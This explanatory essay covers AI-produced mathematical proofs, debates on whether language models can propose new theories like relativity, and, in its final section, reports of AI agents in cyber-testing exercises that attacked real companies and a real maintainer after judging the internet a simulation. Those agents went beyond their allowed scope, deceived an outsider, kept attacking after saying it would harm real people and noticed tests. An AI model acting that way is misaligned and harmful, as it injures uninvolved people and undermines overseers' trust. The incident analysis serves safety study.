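Alpöge does not claim to understand the whole proof. He wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". A written version generated for his own amusement ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or smaller than 1/2. His short outline did not help specialists much. One told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean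 code made it worth taking seriously.

In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes understanding a proof as making it fit in your brain. By that standard, probably nobody understood this proof on the day it appeared. Claude wrote its 17 million lines, and Claude's suggestions are evidence that it grasped parts of the subject well, but a model almost certainly can't take in that many lines at once. Lean makes this unnecessary, because each piece only has to follow from the statements of earlier pieces. Similarly, a large team can build an aircraft that no single engineer understands completely.

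Changing the problem would better test Claude's comprehension. One could ask Claude, without letting it run the Lean code, which step would fail if the chain of lifts were half as long, or which parts of the proof would still hold for a different function. Good answers would show that it could do more than produce a long series of correct steps.

People started to close the gap within days. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows a shorter arrangement by Sernau and gives a written proof that doesn't refer to the Lean code, though it still takes more than 550 pages. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne explain the proof.

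Mathematicians used to become certain that a theorem was true and learn why at the same time, but this episode separated the two. David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, points out that authorship also used to imply that someone could answer questions about the work. Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, now requires contributors to disclose how much of the text they understand.

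### Where the ideas in other proofs came from

In May 2026, another internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that by using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics and constructing a high-dimensional shape. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* suggests that people were unlikely to follow such a tedious path without any sign that it would succeed.

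Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said that AI systems can try all known methods and "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians, so on his view the model's advantage was partly persistence. Fields Medalist Tim Gowers noted that the model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no person should get credit for the solution itself. People could build on the proof quickly. Will Sawin received it over a weekend and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving it, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*.

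The borrowed ideas are sometimes hard to trace. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that builds on his 2016 theorem. He thinks the tricks used to extend the theorem were probably known "in some collective fashion" to specialists in other fields. Perhaps no one person knew both the problem and the tricks, but a model trained on the literature of all these fields could draw on both.

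OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, released on 26 October, shows how missing citations can make a proof seem more original than it is. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that its equations are mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns in OpenAI's October proofs. The computer check in Lean can't detect missing credit because it verifies only that the steps are valid.

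### Sutton's argument about imitation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in June 2026 that a system which imitates examples cannot produce output that is both new and good. To do that, he argued, a system must try different possibilities, judge them and keep those that work (variation, evaluation and selective retention). Natural selection produces new organs this way, without examples to copy.

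The argument against imitation is that an imitator's output is good because it resembles good examples, so the further it departs from them, the less reason there is to expect it to be good. Imitation provides no other standard for judging it. In Popper's account of science, conjectures provide the variation and attempts at refutation provide the evaluation.

François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, replied that language models learn from people who had new ideas. If so, a model that imitates those people might learn how to arrive at new ideas as well as the ideas themselves. A student, for example, can learn from old proofs to move a problem into another number system, then use that technique on a problem none of those proofs mention. This reply has force, but the published record is a poor guide to discovery. Mathematicians publish the argument that worked and seldom the ones that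 failed, so a model trained on their papers gets little evidence of how they told the two apart.

Sutton's negative claim is also too strong if "new" means new to the system, because addition modulo 113 was new to the network that learned it from examples. The claim is more plausible for ideas whose truth can't be determined from any rule in the examples. For those ideas, as in the experiments on new materials, something other than the model has to determine which are true.

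The proofs mostly support the positive half of his argument. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says that Claude drew on earlier research. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude went through 650 failed ideas, with 60 sub-agents to vet them, which is variation and evaluation on a large scale. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids, involved 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine.

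Reinforcement learning evaluates these systems' attempts during training, and proof checkers and other agents can evaluate them during the search. The systems are therefore not pure imitators, and their success does not refute Sutton. But blind variation would not have found the proofs. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, with 100 options at each. A blind search has 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, combinations to try. If a model has learned enough from human proofs to narrow each step to two options, about a million combinations remain, and a computer can check them all. Fleuret's point helps explain why the attempts are good enough for the search to finish, and Sutton's explains how the system finds the one that works.

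The speed of checking results may also help explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in biology. Lean can reject an invalid proof step in moments, whereas Penadés's team needed laboratory work to find out where phage heads get their tails.

### Proving a statement and proposing one

In all of these cases, people had chosen the main statement, often long before. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Erdős stated his in 1946. The proofs meet the standard for a discovery that Wyeth set in his exchange with Demski, but proving a given statement differs from proposing a worthwhile statement or concept. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, acknowledged that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics. Some critics go further and say that models can deduce but cannot form new axioms.

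In March 2026, Terence Tao of UCLA said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The quasi-Riemann proof supplied such a connection. In July, Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University then made a related point in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He imagines Moses bringing down a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured", which would be true but nearly useless because it wouldn't teach anyone how to cure it.

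Merely producing conjectures is easy. A program called Graffiti was already doing it for graph theory, the study of networks, in the 1980s, and mathematicians published proofs of some of them. The difficulty is to find statements that are true, hard to see and useful for something else. A few recent examples come closer to that:

- Language models suggested a conjecture for the paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez that came up in the debate between Demski and Wyeth, and the authors thought it worth including.
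- Tao was trying to prove an inequality about a product of two factors. Experiments with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by varying and scoring them, led him to conjecture that each factor could be bounded separately. ChatGPT proved one of the two conjectures and Tao proved the other.
- One of OpenAI's October proofs concerns the size of certain electronic circuits and contains what Xie calls the signed restriction lemma. (A lemma is a smaller theorem on the way to a larger one.) OpenAI's manuscript used it for circuits with three layers. Xie combined it with known methods to obtain a new limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers.

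The lemma is the most telling of the three because no one had asked for it. Every long proof involves some conjecturing, since the model has to guess many smaller statements that would help and then try to prove them. Most such lemmas are useful only where they first appear, but this one was also useful for a theorem the model had not been trying to prove, though it was a person who noticed this.

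## Whether a model with only old physics could propose relativity

The AI systems in these mathematical cases worked on problems that people had set. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks solving such problems is not enough. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he wants AI to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, as Einstein did. He has proposed testing whether a model that learns only what people knew early in the twentieth century arrives at relativity.

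### Two versions of the test

Reports describe two versions of the test, with different cut-off dates and theories. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quoted Hassabis as proposing a cut-off of 1911, after which the model would have to find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means one with the full range of human mental abilities. Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) describes a version with a cut-off of 1901, in which the model would have to find special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

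Special relativity concerns space and time for observers who move at constant velocities, and general relativity extends it to acceleration and gravity. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the idea from which general relativity grew in a 1907 review article. A model with a 1911 cut-off could have read both, so its main task would be to find the right mathematics for general relativity. The 1901 version is therefore the better test of whether a model can come up with a founding idea.

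### What Einstein had to give up

If someone on a train moving at 30 metres per second throws a ball forward at 10, a person on the platform sees it move at 40. Nineteenth-century physicists expected light to behave in a similar way, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism give only one speed for light. Physicists took this to be its speed through the ether, an invisible substance that supposedly carried light waves. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light and sent the halves along perpendicular paths, but they did not find the difference in travel time that the earth's motion through the ether should have caused.

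Many physicists kept the ether anyway. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel, which cancels the expected signal. Einstein started instead from two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and so is the speed of light in a vacuum. Both can hold only if such observers disagree about time:

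*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *t* and *x* are the time and place of an event as measured on the platform, *t*′ is its time as measured on the train, *v* is the train's speed and *c* is the speed of light. Suppose two lamps 300 metres apart along the track flash at the same moment, as measured on the platform, and the train moves at 60% of the speed of light. Light covers 300 metres in one microsecond, so the formula gives a difference of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75 microseconds, with the lamp further ahead flashing first for the passengers.

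Einstein differed from his predecessors in how he interpreted the formula. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, notes that predecessors such as Henri Poincaré had treated *t*′ as a "fictitious time", whereas Einstein took it to be time itself. He had to give up the belief that everyone shares one universal time. The experiments did not force him to, because Lorentz could explain them without doing so. Huxiu compares absolute time to a condition printed on an exam paper, which candidates use in their answers without asking whether it is true. Physicists consider such a discovery harder than solving a set problem because the false assumption was part of how everyone stated the problem.

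The evidence against Newton's theory of gravity was weaker still. It had one known failure, a tiny unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. There was also an odd coincidence. An object's inertial mass *m*ᵢ determines how strongly it resists a push, and its gravitational mass *m*g determines how strongly gravity pulls it. In a gravitational field of strength *g*, its acceleration is

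*a* = (*m*g/*m*ᵢ) × *g*

Objects all fall at the same rate only if their inertial and gravitational masses are equal. Experiments had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it.

Einstein realised in 1907 that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, and called this the happiest thought of his life. He eventually had to give up the idea that gravity is a force and the assumption that space is Euclidean. In his theory, falling objects follow the straightest possible paths through curved spacetime.

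Einstein took eight years to get from the thought to the theory. In 1912 and 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, then rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations would not reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein corrected the mistake in November 1915 and found that his new equations accounted for Mercury's orbit.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

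Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a language model could not have done what Einstein did. He takes the word "jump" from a letter in which Einstein described the step from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI has mastered induction, which finds patterns in data, and is rapidly mastering deduction, which derives consequences from premises.
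2. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have added Vulcan sooner than rebuild space and time.
3. Deduction could not have produced it either, because axioms are the premises from which deduction starts. Zahavy concedes that a model supplied with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest.
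4. The axioms must therefore have come from abduction. Einstein's was "manipulative" abduction, in which he explored a physical situation in his imagination and drew on remembered sensations of weight and movement.
5. Language models have no such sensations. They manipulate the words of physics as Searle manipulates Chinese characters in his room, so they cannot make the jump.

As a remedy, Zahavy proposes simulated worlds with consistent physics in which an AI can act. He sees Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates environments an agent can control, as an early step. In a future version, an agent might cut the cable of a simulated lift and watch what happens inside.

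According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can perform abduction when it means choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. The limit he claims concerns causes that nobody has yet put into words.

*Position* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) says in its abstract that a language model is "structurally incapable" of the jump. That does not follow from the premises, because the fourth describes how one man reached one theory and the fifth treats his route as the only one. It is also doubtful that sensation was essential. Anyone who knows Newton's laws can deduce that objects in an accelerating box will seem to fall together. Millions of people have felt a lift start to move without taking Einstein's bold step, which was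 to treat this resemblance between gravity and acceleration as an identity.

The second premise depends on the assumption that only a mismatch with data can prompt a new theory. But by Zahavy's own account, a conflict between two ways of doing physics prompted Einstein. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, while Maxwell's theory worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such a conflict in the literature. The AI could then search for assumptions that remove the conflict.

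He has little evidence about actual models. He reports no experiment testing whether a model with only pre-relativity physics could propose relativity, and relies partly on the orbit experiment and on older findings that transformers struggle to work out the rules of arithmetic. However, the network that learned addition modulo 113 did work out such a rule.

Zahavy is right that it is hard to know where to look when the data give no hint. He suggests that scientists rely on strong prior beliefs, such as Kepler's conviction that the sun must be central. The writer Ian Leslie gives the example of Michael Faraday, whose Christian faith in an orderly creation led him to expect that apparently separate forces were connected. A model might learn similar preferences from physicists' writing, but nobody has shown that they would lead it to a new theory.

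### Replies to Zahavy

Several replies offer discoveries that needed no bodily imagination. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, choose Max Planck's proposal of 1900 that matter and radiation exchange energy only in packets of size

*E* = *hν*

where *ν* is the radiation's frequency and *h* is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot object would radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. Planck's packets prevent this, because a high-frequency packet costs more energy than the object's heat can usually supply. His problem and his solution were both mathematical. Balani and Panda also report a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the equations of general relativity largely by deduction, from special relativity and quantum field theory. That shows there is a route without imagined lifts, but not that a model from 1911 could take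 it, because quantum field theory did not exist yet and Feynman knew where he was going.

Balani and Panda think a system will abandon a basic rule only if it faces a physical penalty for being wrong, and that language models face none because writing a false sentence uses no more energy than writing a true one. They cite a test in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% on familiar physics problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty about the next word hardly changed. This is good evidence that the model did not detect when problems were beyond its ability, but weak evidence that discovery requires a physical penalty. An agent whose proof fails a computer check has to use more computing power to try again, so its errors already carry a penalty.

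*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) defines "identity abduction" as proposing that two apparently different structures are the same. The proposal must not be in the prompt, and it must state exactly what corresponds to what, have a checkable consequence, and come before the check. In Farmer's example, a model looked at a diagram from research on the lasting traces of gravitational waves. It proposed that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from the distorted images of distant galaxies, and then verified the match.

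As Farmer says, one such case is enough to refute a universal "cannot", and he claims no more than that. But it is a smaller step than Einstein's, because existing mathematics already determined whether the two structures matched, while Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent could have turned out to be false.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) turns part of the jump into a formal test of whether a model can abandon its natural first answer. In the simplest case, one input leads to one output through a hidden middle stage, and the obvious guess is that this stage contains a single element. The test then limits the stage to three elements and requires an operation that rearranges them, keeps the element on the input-output path in place, and restores the original arrangement when applied twice. The only solution is to invent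 two more elements, which the operation swaps.

Shi and colleagues tested 14 models on puzzles of this type. Three of the models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the added conditions, and found the correct structure in 159 of 162 trials with them. Models can therefore give up a default and invent something to replace it. However, the researchers supplied the conditions that ruled out the default, along with the form of the answer. This is like telling Einstein that time is not absolute and asking him to work out what follows. The researchers acknowledge that proposing the conditions is a further problem.

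### Collins on language and community

The sociologist of science Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, objects on different grounds. He thinks human intelligence lies more in groups than in individual brains. No one person controls English, and people learn it by living among its speakers. Each science also has its own language, which newcomers learn by working with people in the field. When researchers meet something unforeseen, they have to invent new language for it together, and a model trained on what people have already written is not part of that process. His argument does not depend on consciousness, since he says he would be satisfied with a machine that mimicked people perfectly.

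Collins illustrates the point with BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws. BACON searched tables of numbers for combinations that stay constant. Jupiter, for example, is 5.20 times as far from the sun as the earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both about 141, and the cube and square also match for the other planets. Collins objects that BACON received data that already fitted the law, whereas Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what kind of pattern to look for. Collins thinks computers can excel once people have agreed on what counts as data, as in chess, Go and protein folding, but that much of science consists of reaching that agreement.

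This is a fair criticism of BACON, and it applies to Hassabis's test too. Anyone assembling the training data today knows that the Michelson–Morley experiment mattered and that many other puzzles of the 1890s did not. If that knowledge influences what they include, the model will receive a cleaner problem than Einstein did.

The argument is less convincing as a claim about what AI can never do, because it does not separate proposing an idea from getting a community to adopt it. Einstein was a 26-year-old patent clerk when he published special relativity. He had trained as a physicist and followed the journals, so he knew the community's language, but he did not need its agreement to form the hypothesis. He did not need many new words either, because he gave old ones such as "time" and "simultaneous" a new meaning. Other physicists tested and accepted the theory afterwards.

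A model can also take part in a community more fully than BACON could. Agents now read new results, exchange messages with researchers and respond to criticism, and developers can train later models on the outcome. The Claude agent that reported repeats next to a viral enzyme picked out a feature no one had told it to look for. Collins could answer that people had prepared the database and decided whether the finding mattered. So far, no AI system has introduced a concept that changed how a science describes its subject. But Collins's account of how people join a group does not rule out a machine joining one.

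### Models trained on old text

To run Hassabis's test, researchers need a model that has never read about relativity. Asking a current model to forget it is not enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a modern model did not write in period style when shown examples of period prose, and that people could still spot its output after further training. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The table lists four of these models and shows which of Einstein's theories were in print by each model's cut-off.

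| Model | Weights | Training text | Cut-off | Already in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | Neither |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | Special relativity |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | Special relativity, and general in later versions |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | Both |

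None of these projects has tested relativity properly. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) mention Hassabis's question in *Introducing talkie*, but their model's cut-off is too late to test it. They measured how surprising descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model, and found that surprise rose for events after 1930. They also showed it a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked it to write more. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, it saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. That suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation, but proposing relativity would be far harder.

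GPT-1900 comes closest to the test. Its developer used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about observations that contradict the physics of its day. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, lists the photoelectric effect, radiation from hot objects and radioactive decay as examples. These belong to quantum and nuclear physics, not relativity. The prompts also state the contradictions, so the model does not have to find them. That version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, but it could have earned that score by explaining well why the old physics fails, without proposing a new theory.

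Later knowledge is very hard to keep out of the training text. Levine and colleagues filtered theirs for anachronisms, yet an earlier version of Talkie learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the current one learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and AI software that transcribes scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

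*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces how information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM. The library catalogue dated some journals by the year the series began, so volumes published decades later passed the filter. This fault would be especially damaging in a test of whether a model could propose relativity, because physicists publish in long-running journals, such as the one that published Einstein's 1905 paper, which dates from the eighteenth century.

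Modern knowledge can also enter a model when developers teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade Talkie's answers, and an early version began to write in numbered lists, as is typical of the modern web. GPT-1900 learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their model's example answers only from words in the old documents, but the resulting model was still not strong.

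The models' weakness is a greater obstacle than the leaks. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. Only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text came from its collection of scientific papers, and all of its text was in English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German. Some projects use other languages, such as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trained models on Polish text from before 1918. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, though a cut-off of 1901 would leave less. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems might make up some of the difference without revealing any later physics.

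### What a pass or a failure would show

If a model reached special relativity from a 1901 collection with no later text mixed in, the claim that such systems are "structurally incapable" of forming new hypotheses would be false. The idea would be new to the model, and the collection would not have established it, because Lorentz's ether theory explained the same experiments. A model that reached general relativity could also test it without a laboratory, by calculating Mercury's orbit and comparing the result with existing observations.

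Passing the test would mean much less if people had helped the model. A prompt that asks for a theory of light without an ether gives away much of the answer. If the model wrote 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would be using hindsight to make the choice that Einstein's contemporaries found hardest. The model would have to choose its best theory before anyone who knew the answer saw the list. Even then, one success would not establish general intelligence in Hassabis's sense, since he complains that today's systems do brilliantly at some tasks and fail at simple ones.

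*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes a design that prevents some of this. Developers would submit their system and its training procedure before an expert committee chose a historical breakthrough, so they could not prepare the system for relativity in particular. The committee would then supply the knowledge available before that breakthrough, and could repeat the test with other discoveries.

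A failure would be harder to interpret. With the present historical models, it would show only that they are weak. Even a strong model might fail, as nearly every physicist did. Lorentz and Michelson understood the evidence as well as anyone and could form and test hypotheses, yet they kept the ether. If one in a thousand capable physicists of the time would have found special relativity, a model with the same chance on each attempt would still fail all of 100 independent attempts about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

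A model's failure to propose relativity would be more informative if the same model had succeeded at other discoveries from the period. If it repeatedly found new laws within the accepted framework but never questioned an assumption that everyone shared, that would support Zahavy's claim. Researchers could then give it hints one at a time, starting with the conflict between Newton and Maxwell and ending with the suggestion that time might not be universal, and record which hint it needed.

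## Models that judged real surroundings to be a simulation

Lorentz kept the ether theory by supposing that moving objects shrink. In 2026, some AI agents kept a belief about their surroundings in a similar way, by adding an assumption to explain conflicting evidence. They had read in their instructions that they had no internet access, but then found working websites. Either the instructions were wrong or the websites were imitations. Two of the agents decided that the websites were imitations and went on to attack real companies' systems.

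The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of information, the flag, from a target computer. Developers use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack. A model can investigate whether its surroundings are real, so the incidents show how models handle a hypothesis that nobody asked them to form.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during exercises built by the same outside partner. Each prompt described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards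 that normally block hacking.

| Model | Signs that the systems were real | The model's explanation | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Well-known websites, protection against bots, security companies' scanners | An elaborate simulated internet with scripted actors | The session ran out of time |
| An unreleased research model | Genuine security certificates and, later, a real company's name | A sealed replica of the internet, with machines meant for other contestants | The model recognised the company and stopped |
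| Claude Opus 4.7 | A live website with 433 users | The company was real but was part of the exercise | The website stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Computers with no link to its target, one of them holding a person's private information | The computers were part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Early on, Mythos 5 remarked that one site's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and that attacking the real site would not be okay. One step later it was fairly confident, wrongly, that the site was simulated. It never systematically tested whether the site was real.

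The research model did run tests, and it reasoned about the results for about 50,000 tokens. The certificates it examined matched the genuine ones exactly, but one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which it considered too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. The model formed this hypothesis itself, since nothing in the prompt suggested it and the evidence did not settle the question. But it weighed the evidence badly. When Anthropic showed the same observations one at a time to a separate instance of the model, that instance judged that 66% of them pointed to the real internet, compared with only 31% for the model during the exercise.

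Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the cases it covered as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. By September the company had revised its explanation, concluding that the models also showed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm). It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

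### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026, though this time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a real software project and deceive its maintainer, who had no part in the exercise. The model referred to the people it targeted as "personas". According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

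*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with small changes to find out why Mythos 5 had done this. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Software simulated all the results of the model's actions, so the replays could not affect anyone.

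The researchers let Mythos 5 continue its task in some replays and asked it about the maintainer in others. With about four added statements, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 statements added. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

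Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent in the rest. All the models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, so the replays do not show how often they would have started one.

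Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also gave eight models 100 new simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model carried an attack on an outsider to its last stage and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with a full attack | Main reason for not completing one |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
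| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows show why the attack rate alone can mislead. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so it might attack if doing so were easier. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5 and gave better reasons. Anthropic found a smaller improvement in its own simulated exercises, where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The software running those exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures.

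### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Another possible explanation for the newer models' better record is that they more often suspected their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of the institute's exercises, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or better at noticing tests.

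Models can work out unstated facts about their surroundings, just as one worked out which city a set of distances referred to. In April 2026, UK AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and took measures to keep it from learning where it was. According to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

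To measure how accurately a model distinguishes tests from real use, researchers need to know how often it recognises a test and how often it mistakes real use for one. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of their exercises, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A model that always gave this answer would have scored 100%, so this figure alone doesn't show whether Mythos 5 can tell tests from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use. That rate is not negligible for systems that people use millions of times a day. The two figures can't be combined into one measure of accuracy because they come from different models and different questions.

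Recognising a simulation also doesn't ensure good behaviour. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of the institute's exercises that software was making up the results of its actions, and it still broke the rules of the exercise in about a third of them. Because it usually recognised the simulation, its high attack rate is weak evidence of what it would do to real people. Mythos 5's attacks are harder to dismiss as play-acting, since it had already done the same thing to a real person.

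### Misunderstanding, untested belief or indifference

A model may have attacked real systems because it did not understand its situation. This explanation best fits the early version of Opus 4.6. That model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was now impossible, and tried to quit. A software fault stopped it from quitting, and it tried seven more times. It considered the possibility that it was attacking outsiders in only 1% of its recorded thoughts. When Anthropic later asked what it was attacking, it never said that its targets were probably unrelated to the exercise.

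The same explanation fits Mythos 5 less well. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only about 1% of its steps. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included the false statement about internet access. But the copies' judgements show that the model could recognise the signs. In the institute's replays, Mythos 5 also correctly answered questions about the changed situation, which is the usual evidence of comprehension.

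A second explanation is that a model formed a wrong hypothesis and did not test it. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part, since it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of the replays. Yet when asked who had granted permission, it answered every time that nobody had. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model accessed the site, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7's actions therefore depended on its belief about permission, which it could have checked.

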